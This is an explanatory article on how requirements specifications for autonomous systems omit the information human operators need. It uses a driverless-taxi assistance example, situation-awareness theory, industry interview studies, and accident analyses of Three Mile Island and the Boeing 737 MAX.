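# Functional requirements that omit what the operator needs to know, and the effect on autonomous system safety

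## What a functional requirement says and what an operator needs to know

A functional requirement states what a system must do, usually in one sentence of the form "the system shall ...". Engineers build autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, crewless ships and automated power plants, from long lists of these requirements. Most such systems also have an operator who supervises the machine, helps it when it gets stuck or takes over from it, either on site or remotely. The operator needs certain information in time to act well, but the lists often include no requirement to provide it. A machine can then meet every requirement in its specification while its operator lacks the information needed to prevent harm, as has happened in several serious accidents.

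### The specification and the people who work from it

A requirements specification is the document, database or model that collects all the requirements for a system. Buyers, users and regulators describe what they want, and engineers turn those wishes into obligations on the machine. *System Requirements Definition*, an article by Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), uses a coffee maker as an example. The user needs it to stop heating the water at the temperature they chose. The requirement is that the coffee maker shall stop its heating function at the selected temperature. The wording barely changes, but the viewpoint moves from a person outside the machine to an engineer looking inside it. Under the definition in SEBoK's *System Requirement (glossary)*, which comes from an international standard, system requirements are measurable and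 specify the system from the supplier's perspective.

When one organisation buys from another, the customer can help write the requirements by setting the intended context of use, the performance that users should reach and the test procedure, according to the National Research Council's *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007).

Designers use the specification to decide what to build, and testers use it to decide what to check. If the specification omits a fact the operator needs, no designer is responsible for supplying it, and no test fails when it is missing. A good designer may supply it anyway, but no requirement prevents a later engineer from removing it to save bandwidth.

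Engineers already know how to make a vague requirement precise. NASA's *Technical Requirements Definition* calls for complete sentences with one "shall" each, a recorded reason, and enough detail for someone to verify the finished product. It gives the example of a thrust vector controller, the mechanism that tilts a rocket engine to steer. In the first version, the controller must "provide vehicle control about the pitch and yaw axes", which nobody could test. In the rewrite, it must tilt the engine by up to 9 degrees, accurate to within a tenth of a degree, at up to 5 degrees per second, with a force of 40,000 pounds. NASA calls such figures performance requirements because they specify how well the system carries out a function, and figures can also be set for what an operator needs to know.

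### Functional, information and presentation requirements

One of the sample requirements in the article by Katz and colleagues has the coffee maker refuse to brew if its container is not fully in place. As a functional requirement it is fine. SWEBOK's *Software Requirements*, a chapter of the equivalent reference work for software, describes a functional requirement as one whose behaviour a finite set of test steps can validate, and here the steps are easy: pull the container out, press start, check that nothing happens. But the person who pressed start now has no coffee and no idea why. (The sample is only an illustration, and a real specification might deal with the matter elsewhere.)

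An information requirement would fill this gap by specifying what an operator must be able to know, when, and how accurately, to make a given decision. For the coffee maker, the requirement would be that within one second of pressing start, the user shall be able to know that the machine has not started because the container is out of place. A presentation requirement specifies how the machine shows this, for instance with a red light beside the container and two beeps.

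The information an operator needs is distinct from how it is presented, though the two are easily confused because both end up on a screen. In *The Role of Situation Awareness and Cognitive Engineering in Future Weapon Requirements*, Endsley recommends an analysis that concentrates on "what people need to know, not how they know it", because how they know it changes with situations, individuals and new technology. The National Research Council describes a design method that makes the same distinction. Designers list the information that each piece of mental work needs, then specify how to represent it, and only then sketch displays. A team that starts with sketches can spend a long time debating details such as colour without noticing that information is missing. The requirement "the system must be intuitive to use", which the Council gives as an example of vagueness, does not identify any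 information the operator needs.

Engineers have a rule that requirements should specify what the system must do and leave open how the design achieves it. Information requirements follow this rule. For example, "The operator shall be able to know the water level to within 10 centimetres" lets the designer choose a dial, a numeric display or a spoken readout.

Nuclear regulation shows that an analysis of functions can include the operator's information from the start. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, has a model for reviewing how plant designers deal with human factors. For each high-level function, such as removing heat from the reactor, it asks the designer to identify:

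- the conditions that indicate a need for the function
- the parameters that indicate it is available
- the parameters that indicate it is operating, such as a flow reading
- the parameters that indicate it is achieving its purpose, such as the water level in the reactor vessel returning to normal
- the parameters that indicate someone can or should stop it

The distinction between "operating" and "achieving its purpose" matters because water can flow through a pipe without reaching the vessel, and an operator who has only the flow reading will believe that the cooling works. When designers later analyse individual tasks, the NRC also has them consider the units, precision and accuracy of each parameter, and the feedback that lets operators judge whether their own actions were adequate.

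### A blocked path

Suppose a driverless taxi stops on a two-lane street behind a parked van. Its specification includes the functional requirement "The vehicle shall request assistance when its path is blocked," so the taxi sends a request to an assistant in an office, who can approve a path around the van through the oncoming lane.

The taxi has now fully met its requirement, whether the assistant has a good view of the street, one blurred frame, or just a line of text. The requirement doesn't specify what she must be able to see, how old the picture may be, or whether the taxi must tell her what its software has already determined about the van.

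The information to fill in depends on the assistant's decision, which is whether the oncoming lane will stay clear for long enough. In this example, the taxi needs 8 seconds to pass the van and moves 30 metres forward while doing so. Another 3 seconds go by between the camera taking a picture and the taxi moving off: half a second for the picture to arrive, 2 seconds for the assistant to decide, and half a second for her command to take effect. At 50 kilometres per hour, an oncoming car covers about 153 metres in those 11 seconds. Adding the taxi's own 30 metres gives 183, so she needs to see roughly 190 metres of the lane. She also needs to know how old the picture is, because the oncoming car moves 7 metres in half a second, which she can allow for, but 42 metres in 3 seconds.

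The functional requirement can stay as it is, with these statements added:

- The system shall give the assistant a view of the oncoming lane to at least 190 metres ahead of the vehicle.
- Each image shall reach the assistant within 0.5 seconds of the camera taking it.
- The system shall inform the assistant whenever the newest image is more than 0.5 seconds old.
- The system shall inform the assistant how the vehicle has classified the obstacle (parked vehicle, queue of traffic, unknown).
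- The system shall inform the assistant of every moving object that the vehicle is tracking in the oncoming lane.
- The system shall inform the assistant, before she approves a path, of the exact path that the vehicle will follow.

A designer can build to each line, a tester can check it, and no line prescribes a screen layout. The numbers depend on assumptions, however. On a road with traffic at 80 kilometres per hour, the same calculation gives about 274 metres, so whoever writes "190" should also write down where it came from. Leveson's *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* gives an example of this practice from the specification of TCAS, the equipment on airliners that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. TCAS must handle aircraft closing horizontally at up to 1,200 knots, and the specification records the assumption behind that figure, which is that each aircraft flies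 at no more than 600 knots. Leveson writes that without such notes, numbers tend to become "gospel" and everyone is afraid to change them.

### The operator as a controller

The assistant needs to know how the software classified the van, even though she can see the van herself. Treating her as a controller, in the sense that a thermostat is one, explains why.

A controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. For a thermostat, the control action is switching the heater on or off, the controlled process is the heater and the room, and the feedback is the measured temperature. The controller chooses its actions based on its process model, which is its picture of the process and the surroundings. A thermostat's process model is a single number, while an operator's is everything she currently believes about the machine and the world around it. Feedback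 keeps the model correct. If the feedback is missing, late or wrong, the model becomes inaccurate, and even a careful, well-trained operator will then choose an action that suits a situation that no longer exists.

An autonomous system has at least two controllers, one above the other. The taxi's software controls the wheels and brakes, using its own process model of the street. The assistant controls the taxi, including its software, so her process model has to cover the state of both the software and the street. For example, if the software has classified the van as the last vehicle in a queue, it may plan to pull back in directly behind the next car, where there is no gap. Video of the street alone would not show her that classification or plan.

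An operator also needs to be told which mode the automation is in, because the mode determines how it responds to inputs. TCAS issues traffic advisories, which show where a nearby aircraft is, and resolution advisories, which instruct the pilot to climb or descend. One constraint that Leveson reproduces lets pilots select a mode that shows only traffic advisories, on the assumption that they will use it while approaching parallel runways. A pilot who has forgotten selecting that mode will see no instruction to climb and conclude that no evasive action is needed. The pilot's process model is then wrong if TCAS would have issued an instruction in its normal mode.

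Leveson argues that a specification must include requirements for the human operator and the human-computer interface. In one of her TCAS examples, the pilot must not manoeuvre on the basis of a traffic advisory alone. This requirement on the pilot's behaviour also implies an information requirement, because the pilot can follow it only if they can tell a traffic advisory from a resolution advisory.

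### Three levels of situation awareness

Requirements need a more precise description of the operator's understanding than "everything she believes about the machine and the world." Human-factors researchers use the term situation awareness, which Endsley defined in 1988 as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation (Level 1), comprehending what they mean (Level 2), and projecting their status into the near future (Level 3).

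In the example of the taxi behind the van, a motorcycle is coming the other way, 120 metres off. At Level 1 the assistant perceives the van, its flashing hazard lights, the motorcycle and its distance. At Level 2 she understands that the van will not move off by itself, so waiting behind it is useless, and that the motorcycle is riding towards the taxi at about 50 kilometres per hour. At Level 3 she projects that during the 8-second manoeuvre the motorcycle would cover 111 metres and the taxi 30. Together that is more than the 120 metres between them, so they would meet before the taxi was back in its own lane. She therefore waits for the motorcycle to pass and then approves the path.

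Each level can have its own information requirements. If a specification covers only Level 1, the assistant has to estimate speeds from a video image and do the calculation in her head, under time pressure. A specification that covers Level 3 might require the system to report how many seconds remain until the nearest oncoming vehicle arrives. Which information she needs depends on her task. The National Academies, in work on equipment for soldiers, define situation awareness requirements as the dynamic information that supports each of a soldier's tasks and objectives. Analysts therefore have to start with the operator's goals, or the hazards the operator is supposed to prevent, and work back to the information the operator needs.

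### Four ways of being uninformed

Suppose the assistant approves the path and the taxi meets the motorcycle head-on. "She did not know about the motorcycle" could describe four different failures:

| Failure | What happened in the taxi case |
|---|---|
| Never sensed | The cameras cannot pick out a motorcycle beyond 100 metres |
| Sensed but not sent | The radar tracked the motorcycle, but the link to the office carries only video from a camera aimed at the van |
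| Sent but not noticed | The motorcycle was a few pixels wide in one of six video panels, and she was looking at another |
| Noticed but not understood | She saw it and took it to be parked |

Endsley draws a similar chain, from sensors through the system and its interface to the operator, with some of the available knowledge lost along the way. In her slides' figures for errors by pilots and air traffic controllers, half of the Level 1 errors came from failing to monitor or observe data that was present. This was also the largest single cause of all situation awareness errors, at 30 percent. The slides do not include the counts behind these percentages, so they are best treated as rough. Even so, they are a reason for caution about sending the operator more data. More data does not help an operator who overlooks what is already on the screen, and it gives her more to search through.

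A specification can directly state what the system must sense and send. If the view must extend to 190 metres, a tester puts a motorcycle at that distance and checks whether it appears in the picture that arrives at the office. Where no affordable sensor can see that far, the specification can at least require the system to indicate to the assistant where its view ends, so that she does not mistake an unseen stretch of road for an empty one.

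No wording can guarantee that an operator will notice and understand something. A presentation requirement can make it more likely, for example by having the system outline every moving object in the oncoming lane. The specification can also set the result that a trial must produce, such as 19 out of 20 trained assistants refusing the path when a motorcycle is 120 metres away. But someone has to run the trial to find out whether the system meets that requirement, and then infer from twenty people in a simulator how everyone who does the job will perform, including on a night shift with three other taxis waiting. NRC's *Integrated System Validation* requires above all that test methods support a logical and defensible inference from the tests to the performance of the real system. Much smaller trials can still expose gross failures. The National Research Council expects even three to five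 participants to give warning of a major usability problem, for example when none of them can complete the task.

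## Why specifications leave the operator's information out

Adding the six statements for the taxi's assistant took some arithmetic but no new technology, so difficulty alone does not explain why specifications omit such statements. Some causes lie in how engineers define a system, and others in how companies divide the work and pay for it. Most of the evidence for these causes is testimony from people who do this work.

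### The operator as part of the environment

Before writing requirements, engineers decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its environment. *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook* (Lempia and Miller, 2009) sets out a careful method for doing this. Lempia and Miller, of the avionics company Rockwell Collins, wrote it for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as advice rather than certification policy. In their method, the engineer lists the quantities the system senses, called monitored variables, and those it directly affects, called controlled variables. Their running example is the thermostat of an Isolette, an incubator for premature babies. The thermostat monitors the air temperature and the settings entered by a nurse, who is outside the system boundary, and it controls the heater and the temperature display.

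The boundary can be drawn there, but whatever the nurse must know has to cross it and so should appear in the list of controlled variables. It can get left out when engineers assume that someone on the other side will supply it. Lempia and Miller warn that such requirements are easy to miss without a clear boundary, and that a clear boundary matters most when several organisations build the system. In the taxi example, the vehicle team might assume that the office software works out how old each picture is, while the office team assumes that the vehicle sends the age with the picture. Each team's specification looks complete, but the assistant gets a picture of unknown age.

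One of the handbook's rules of thumb could make this worse. To decide whether a variable belongs on the list, the engineer asks whether it would still exist without the system. The air temperature would, but the automation's current mode and plan would not, because they exist only inside the automation. An engineer who applied the rule literally would leave out facts that the operator of an autonomous machine can get nowhere else.

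In Lempia and Miller's incubator example, the first list includes only one item of feedback for the nurse, the displayed temperature. They then write out an ordinary use of the incubator step by step and notice that the nurse has to know when the thermostat has finished starting up, because only then can she configure it. So they add "thermostat status". They may have left it out on purpose, since they built the example to teach the method, but the omission is believable even in a device with half a dozen variables.

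### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave her the tasks they could not think how to automate. Nobody planned these tasks as a job, and the operator may get little help with them. She typically has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, so the system depends on her most when something unusual happens.

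Bainbridge's argument explains why information requirements are missing, because engineers derive functional requirements from the machine's functions. They break "drive to the destination" down into functions such as steering, braking and route planning, and write requirements for each. Deciding whether the oncoming lane is clear when the software cannot tell is the operator's task, so it doesn't appear in the breakdown. The specification therefore stops at the vehicle's request for assistance and omits the information the operator needs to respond.

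The team may also not know at the start which tasks will be left to the operator. For *Requirements Strategy for Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (2024), Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues interviewed 13 people at 12 automotive companies. One of them, a human factors expert at a supplier, said that an autonomous driving team cannot break requirements down at the beginning because it does not yet know what the sensors can detect or what the system can do. If road tests reveal that the taxis cannot judge gaps in oncoming traffic, the assistant has a new decision to make, long after everyone has agreed the requirements.

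The usual order of work adds to the delay. Lempia and Miller recommend describing the "sunny day" behaviour first, in which nothing goes wrong, and adding failures and exceptions later. This order suits a thermostat better than a system whose operator takes over from automation, because that operator deals almost entirely with failures and exceptions. A project that runs short of time may never give these cases as much attention as normal operation.

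Bainbridge based her argument on how design proceeds, not on a count of specifications. It fits an account in *Cognitive Engineering* by Gersh, McKneely and Remington (2005) of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a US research centre for defence and space where all three worked. They wrote that if designers do not integrate hardware, software and human interaction, the operator has to do so on top of the job itself. They also reported that the laboratory's engineering culture did not require designers to take people into account. Their account covers a single laboratory two decades ago, and they were campaigning to change it.

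### A job for the interface team

Many companies treat whatever the operator sees as "interface" and give it to a separate team. For *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development*, Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten professionals at Swedish automotive companies, including Volvo and Autoliv. Most said that human factors expertise went mainly into the human-machine interface. Most also reported little or no direct contact between human factors experts and the engineers who develop the automated driving. One expert could reach the developers only through their group leader. Another said that an attempt to put an interface expert in every team failed because the company had too few.

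Interface designers can show the operator only the information that the vehicle sends. Suppose the taxi's engineers fix the format of the messages to the office in the first year of the project, and each message carries the vehicle's position, its speed and a video stream. In the third year, the interface designers discover that the assistant also needs to know how the software has classified the obstacle, but the message has no field for this. Adding one means changing and retesting the software at both ends of the link, so the designers are likely to rely on the video instead. Lempia and Miller see a danger in defining physical interfaces, such as message formats, without also identifying the quantities that the system monitors and controls.

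Contracts make the change even harder. Muhammad and colleagues point out in the Swedish study that vehicle manufacturers write many of the requirements and pass them on to suppliers. A supplier that has agreed a price for meeting a list of requirements has little reason to propose another requirement.

Many of these companies now use agile methods, in which small teams build and revise a product in short cycles without waiting for a complete specification. In principle, this should help, because operators can try early versions and complain. But *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (2021) notes that teams which reject comprehensive upfront requirements cannot use a specification to bring human factors into their decisions. Most of the Swedish interviewees thought that human factors got too little consideration, and they partly blamed the short cycles.

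Specifications can omit what the operator needs to know even when engineers want it included. In the 12-company study, an engineering manager told Muhammad and colleagues that the developers had always wanted the human factors requirements, but that the designers did not take part in the planning sessions where teams agreed on their work.

### Needs that look untestable

Engineers learn to reject requirements that nobody can test, and "the operator shall understand what the vehicle is doing" looks like one. In Muhammad and colleagues' study of Swedish companies, a human factors expert said that mature tests are formalised and that human factors lacked that formality. Several others called human factors experiments slow and expensive. Gersh and colleagues at the Applied Physics Laboratory complained that designers too often had to choose between costly full-mission simulations and handbook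 estimates of human ability, neither of which had proved satisfactory.

Testing whether the information arrives is much easier than testing whether the operator understands it. Lempia and Miller ask for an acceptable latency (delay) and tolerance (error) for every controlled variable, including displayed values. A tester can therefore measure how late and how inaccurate the displayed temperature is without a nurse in the room. A project that omits an information need because comprehension is hard to test also omits the latency and tolerance requirements that it could have tested.

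One vehicle safety engineer in the Swedish study said that it is hard to argue from tests and simulations that a safety case is complete, so it might be better to argue from requirements. On that view, if a need is hard to test, that is a reason to write down more about it.

### Analyses that engineers cannot use

Human factors specialists study what operators need to know, but their results often fail to become requirements. According to Lintern's *Integration of Cognitive Requirements into System Design*, designers of complex, first-of-a-kind systems rarely make effective use of the products of cognitive analysis, the study of how people think and decide in their work. Lintern assumes that this is because the products do not make their design implications explicit. He adds that systems engineers' own analyses miss the essential properties of cognitive requirements. His project starts from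 this explanation and does not test it.

The problem is easier to see in an example from Lintern's *Analysis of Cognitive Work for Large-Scale Socio-Technical Systems* (2009), which reproduces part of a table about the weapons director on an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew direct fighters. The director must detect and track the primary threats, which is hard because the screen is cluttered and the director has to remember the history of each track. The proposed solution is a set of symbols that flag major threats, such as high, fast aircraft.

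A display designer could use this, but the table goes straight from the mental work to a presentation, without stating the information requirement in between. An engineer would still have to find out which tracks count as major threats, how soon after detection the director must know about one, and how many false flags are tolerable. According to Lintern, analyses that start from cognitive theory have the opposite weakness, because specialists can check them against the theory but their link to the design problem is often unclear.

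McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, made a similar diagnosis of US military acquisition. Most of them worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They wrote that findings about how people work with automation were not reaching operational systems. Programme managers, engineers and developers were generally unfamiliar with the findings, and there was no systematic process for applying them. Users and designers talked about "transparency", but it was unclear what the word meant as a design requirement. The paper presents this diagnosis as a general observation and gives no count of programmes to support it.

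To remedy this, they did the translation themselves. They screened 76 research papers, summarised 39, sorted the guidance into ten themes and rewrote it as "shall" statements. One statement is that the system shall provide information about how the automation's activities may evolve in the future. It is worded as a requirement, but no system could fail it because it sets no time range or level of accuracy. It is at the same stage as NASA's first draft for the rocket engine controller.

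McDermott and colleagues deliberately left their statements general and expect each project to tailor them after interviewing experts. For example, one statement is that a person shall be able to give the automation information that its algorithms did not take into account. For a planning tool that calculates fuel use, this becomes a requirement that a commander or logistician can enter what they know about troop speed, given the expected casualties and the weight of the supplies. A project that copies the general statement and skips the interviews will have a specification that mentions the operator but does not identify what the operator needs.

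Lintern thinks behavioural scientists too often tell systems engineers how to do systems engineering, and he cites the National Research Council's work on human-system integration as an example. He would rather put cognitive analysis into documents that US defence acquisition already requires, and he names the human systems integration strategy, the manpower estimate, the information support plan and the training plan. This avoids a quarrel over method, but these plans and estimates accompany a system's specification and are not part of it. The engineers who build from the specification may never see an information need unless someone copies it into the specification.

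### Cost and training

Every item of information costs money to sense, transmit, display and test. Lempia and Miller use a sophisticated operator interface and minimal cost as their example of conflicting goals. Their thermostat starts with only two goals, to keep the infant at a safe and comfortable temperature and to make the thermostat as cheaply as possible, and neither mentions the nurse. Dropping the status indicator would directly serve the goal of low cost, whereas keeping it would serve the temperature goal only through what the nurse does with it.

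Describing an automatic function in a manual also means that someone has to teach it, and a regulator may ask for simulator time. A manufacturer that has promised its customers little retraining, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, therefore has a reason not to tell operators about a new function. Outsiders cannot easily determine how often this incentive decides what goes into a specification, because companies seldom publish their reasons for leaving something out.

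The saving may also be smaller than it looks. Gersh and colleagues argue that deficiencies in the design become problems in operation that only highly skilled users can overcome, which increases the need for training. The manufacturer usually still keeps the saving, because the airline or military unit that operates the system pays for that training.

### The case for leaving it out

Leaving design decisions out of requirements is good practice, and Lempia and Miller extend this rule to what the operator sees and touches. Their method includes writing operational concepts, which are scripts of how people will use the system, and they advise engineers to leave operator interface details out of them. In the incubator script, the nurse sets a temperature range, but the script does not specify whether she moves pointers on a dial or presses keys on a keypad. They advise this because it is too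 early to commit to a physical interface and because a script without such details fits a wider range of systems. They still consider the interface important. They mention several aircraft accidents that investigators traced to poor interface design, and they say that teams often design the interface in parallel with the rest of the system.

The handbook's advice under the heading "Avoid Operator Interface Details" covers how the system presents information. It gives no support for omitting the information itself, although an engineer who read only the heading might conclude that the operator's information can wait. Lempia and Miller want the operational concepts to identify the information that operators need as feedback. For anything on a display, they tell engineers to define variables that describe the information independently of its format. Their example is a display that shows a pilot's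 altitude in yellow as a warning and in blinking red when the situation is hazardous. They leave the colours to the interface designers and keep two variables in the requirements: the altitude, and a status that can be normal, warning or hazard.

The distinction between content and presentation is mostly sound, but a display can also carry information that nobody listed. The needle of a dial altimeter shows the altitude, and its movement shows how fast the altitude is changing. If the specification lists only altitude, a designer can replace the dial with digits and meet every requirement, but the pilot can no longer easily see the rate of change. To prevent this, the team has to find out what pilots learn from the dial besides the altitude, and then list the rate as a separate item.

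Uncertainty is a stronger reason for omission. Early in a novel project, a figure such as 190 metres would be a guess. Wrong requirements cost money to change, and someone has to maintain every requirement. The expert who said that teams cannot break requirements down at the start of an autonomous driving project had a point. But uncertainty about the number justifies leaving only the number open. The taxi team can write on the first day that the assistant shall have a view of the oncoming lane to a distance still to be determined, which keeps the distance on the list of things to settle. Lempia and Miller similarly prefer an incorrect written definition of the system boundary, which the team can improve, to no definition at all.

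### How often specifications omit it

Companies keep most of their specifications confidential, so it is hard to check the claim that specifications rarely state the operator's information needs. Interviewees in the 12-company study by Muhammad and colleagues described different practices. A requirements researcher and tester at a vehicle manufacturer said that teams typically do not document human factors requirements explicitly upfront. An engineering manager at another manufacturer said that their team documented all of these requirements in one tool, and that this worked well. A third interviewee described a company that starts from people's physical and cognitive requirements and breaks these down into engineering requirements for the car.

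The sample was small and probably not typical. The researchers looked for people with human factors expertise, and 13 of the 39 they contacted took part. Companies that employ such people may well do better than average. The term "human factors requirement" is also much broader than "information requirement". In one example from the study, a vehicle should move towards the edge of its lane when a truck approaches, for the comfort of the people inside. A company could document dozens of requirements like that and none about what a driver must know to take over.

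Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, counted something closer to operator information, though mostly in published standards, reports and research papers. They started with 72 candidate sources, kept 14 and extracted 361 requirements, which they sorted into 6 categories and 21 subcategories. They then tested the scheme on 448 requirements from 19 other sources in six fields, and 412 of these fitted one of the subcategories.

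| What the requirements concern | First set (361) | Second set (448) |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the robot, now and in the near future | 35 | 40 |
| Access to the robot's data | 6 | 10 |
| Notice of mode changes | 10 | 6 |
| Reasons for the robot's recommendations | 23 | 23 |
| Limits of decision aids | 3 | 0 |
| Design of displays and warnings | 25 | 64 |
| Recovery from failures | 11 | 1 |
| Override and shutdown | 11 | 4 |

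The category that Mavridou and colleagues call information sharing and awareness holds 56 of the first 361 requirements, 35 of them on the robot's status. But five of the 56 concern what the robot should know about the person, and some operator information is in other categories. The first five rows of the table add up to 77 requirements in the first set, or 21 percent, and 79 in the second, or 18 percent. So people who write about human-robot teamwork ask for operator information fairly often, but seldom for the kind an operator needs when the automation reaches its limits. Only three requirements in the first set, and none in the second, have a decision aid notify the operator that it cannot handle a problem.

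The gaps also differ by field. In the second set, none of the requirements from aerospace, emergency response or healthcare concern mode changes, and none of those for social and service robots concern the robot's status. Manufacturing supplies 39 of the 40 requirements on the physical workspace. All the aerospace requirements in that set came from two sources, so they are weak evidence of what would be an alarming gap in such a heavily automated field.

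Mavridou and colleagues conclude from the low number of statements about failure, restart and handover that specifications have a real gap. They may be right, and the habit of describing normal operation first would help explain it. But the number of statements is a poor measure of coverage, because one sentence may be enough to require an override, while the layout of a shared workspace can take dozens. The number of sources with no override requirement at all would be more informative.

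The counts also describe only what people write when they set out to cover teamwork, so they cannot show how often ordinary specifications leave it out. The team accepted only sources with explicit requirements, design guidance or specification patterns for people and robots working together. From the second group of sources, it then discarded 375 of 823 candidate statements because they described a robot acting alone or otherwise did not concern teamwork. A project specification that never mentions the operator could not have entered either set.

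The evidence supports the claim that some specifications omit information the operator needs, and people in the car industry, military acquisition and a defence laboratory give compatible accounts of why. It does not establish that specifications "rarely" include this information. Testing that would require taking a sample of real specifications, listing the decisions each one leaves to a person, and checking whether a requirement supplies the information for each decision. Neither the interviews nor the taxonomy included such a test. How often specifications omit the information probably varies a great deal by industry, because some standards, notably in nuclear power, already require it.

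## Three accidents in which operators lacked information

Accident investigators can obtain design documents, test results and recorded data that companies normally keep confidential. Their reports therefore show, for a few systems, what the design relied on a person to do and what that person could know at the time. An operator action that a design or its safety argument relies on to prevent harm is called a credited human action. At Three Mile Island, in the Boeing 737 MAX and in Uber's test car, designers credited operators with actions without making sure that they would have the information needed to take them. The missing information contributed much more in some of these cases than in others.

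### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost the flow of water that carried heat away from its cooling loop. Pressure in the loop rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut itself down, all as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and twenty-two minutes, until operators closed a second valve in the same pipe. By then the core was badly damaged. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) lists no deaths or injuries and a cost of 973 million US dollars.

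The design left it to operators to isolate a leak like this one, so they needed to know whether the relief valve had closed. The control panel had a lamp for the valve, but according to BTW Media's account of the control room's instruments, it showed only that the control system had sent an electrical command to close. The operators took the lamp as feedback on the valve's position, so in their process model the valve was closed.

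Operators also had to keep enough water over the core, but no instrument directly measured the water level in the reactor vessel. They inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure in the loop. Normally, a high level in the tank means the loop is full. But the valve on top of the tank was stuck open, so the level there rose while the vessel was losing water. The operators feared overfilling the loop and cut back the emergency water that would have kept the core covered.

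The operators also missed information that the panel did show. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency feedwater pumps were running, but he did not notice two lights indicating that a valve on each line was closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. In the NRC's terms, the pumps were operating but not achieving their purpose, because no water was reaching the steam generators, which remove heat from the loop. Eight minutes passed before the operators found the closed valves and opened them.

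The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that equipment failures started the accident and contributed to the operators' failure to recognise the state of the plant. It also found that the operators' training was deficient and that their mistakes turned what should have been a minor incident into a major accident. The operators had other evidence of a leak: a hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling pressure. The hot drain pipe was weak evidence, because a leaking valve had kept it hot before the accident. A well-trained crew might have inferred the leak from these signs together, but they would not have needed to if they had had a reading of the valve's actual position.

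The valve lamp and the vessel level illustrate different kinds of omission. The lamp would probably have satisfied a requirement such as "the panel shall indicate relief valve status." The designers provided no measurement of the vessel level, so no improvement to the panel could have helped.

Someone could have identified both needs before the accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. The President's Commission counted this incident among the warnings that the companies failed to analyse adequately or act on. The instrumentation rules that the NRC wrote after 1979 include requirements for a direct indication of relief-valve position and for instruments that reveal inadequate core cooling.

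### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface of the tail. MCAS acted on a single sensor's reading of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong. When the pilots corrected this with the trim switches on their control wheels, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. False readings set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, and 346 people died.

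According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement of the stabiliser, counter it with the normal controls, and take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the control column. Boeing also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off its electric motor.

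The flight-test guidance behind these assumptions did not define "immediate" in seconds. A US House committee that investigated the aircraft reported in 2020 that regulators' guidance elsewhere assumed a response within four seconds, and that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator.

Boeing assumed that pilots would cope with unintended MCAS operation, so it rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The NTSB explains that the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training depend on this rating, so the optimistic assumption about pilots led to less strict requirements for the aircraft.

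Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but it produced the fault by moving the stabiliser directly. The test pilots felt the force on the column, saw the trim wheel turn and saw the nose drop. The simulation left out the other effects of a false sensor reading. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. Pilots are meant to respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, but the real problem was that MCAS was already lowering it.

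US regulations already required alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify an abnormal condition and determine the right action, and to be understandable even when there are several at once. But nobody had turned this general requirement into a specific one for a failed angle-of-attack sensor on an aircraft with MCAS. An assessment could find each alert satisfactory by itself without considering what pilots would conclude from all of them together.

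Two further omissions made the diagnosis harder. Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual, so the Lion Air pilots had no description of the function they were trying to counteract. On most aircraft, the alert meant to warn pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work. Boeing's requirements did call for this alert as standard, but the display software tied it to an optional indicator that many airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and told airlines only after the first crash. The alert might not have saved either flight, since a sensor disagreement means little to a pilot who does not know that an automatic function acts on data from one of them.

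A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the day before with the same fault. They noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and switched off its motor. When they switched it on again, the problem returned, so they switched it off for the rest of the flight. They landed safely, so the available information could be enough. On the accident flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The pilots repeatedly countered it but never switched off the motor.

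The Ethiopian crew had more information, because in November 2018 the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to switch off the motor and leave it off. The recorded data indicate that the crew did switch it off, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. The data are consistent with the motor being on again about 32 seconds before impact, and MCAS made its last movement five seconds after the pilots' final trim inputs. The crew evidently knew of the instruction, but it did not enable them to control the aircraft.

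The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. One was to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure can set off before assuming that pilots will respond correctly, and another was to develop methods for checking such assumptions. The board also wanted design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots which action comes first, with better-organised information and possibly fewer messages. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once per event, made the disagreement alert work on every aircraft, and described MCAS in the manual. The FAA required simulator training before pilots flew the aircraft again.

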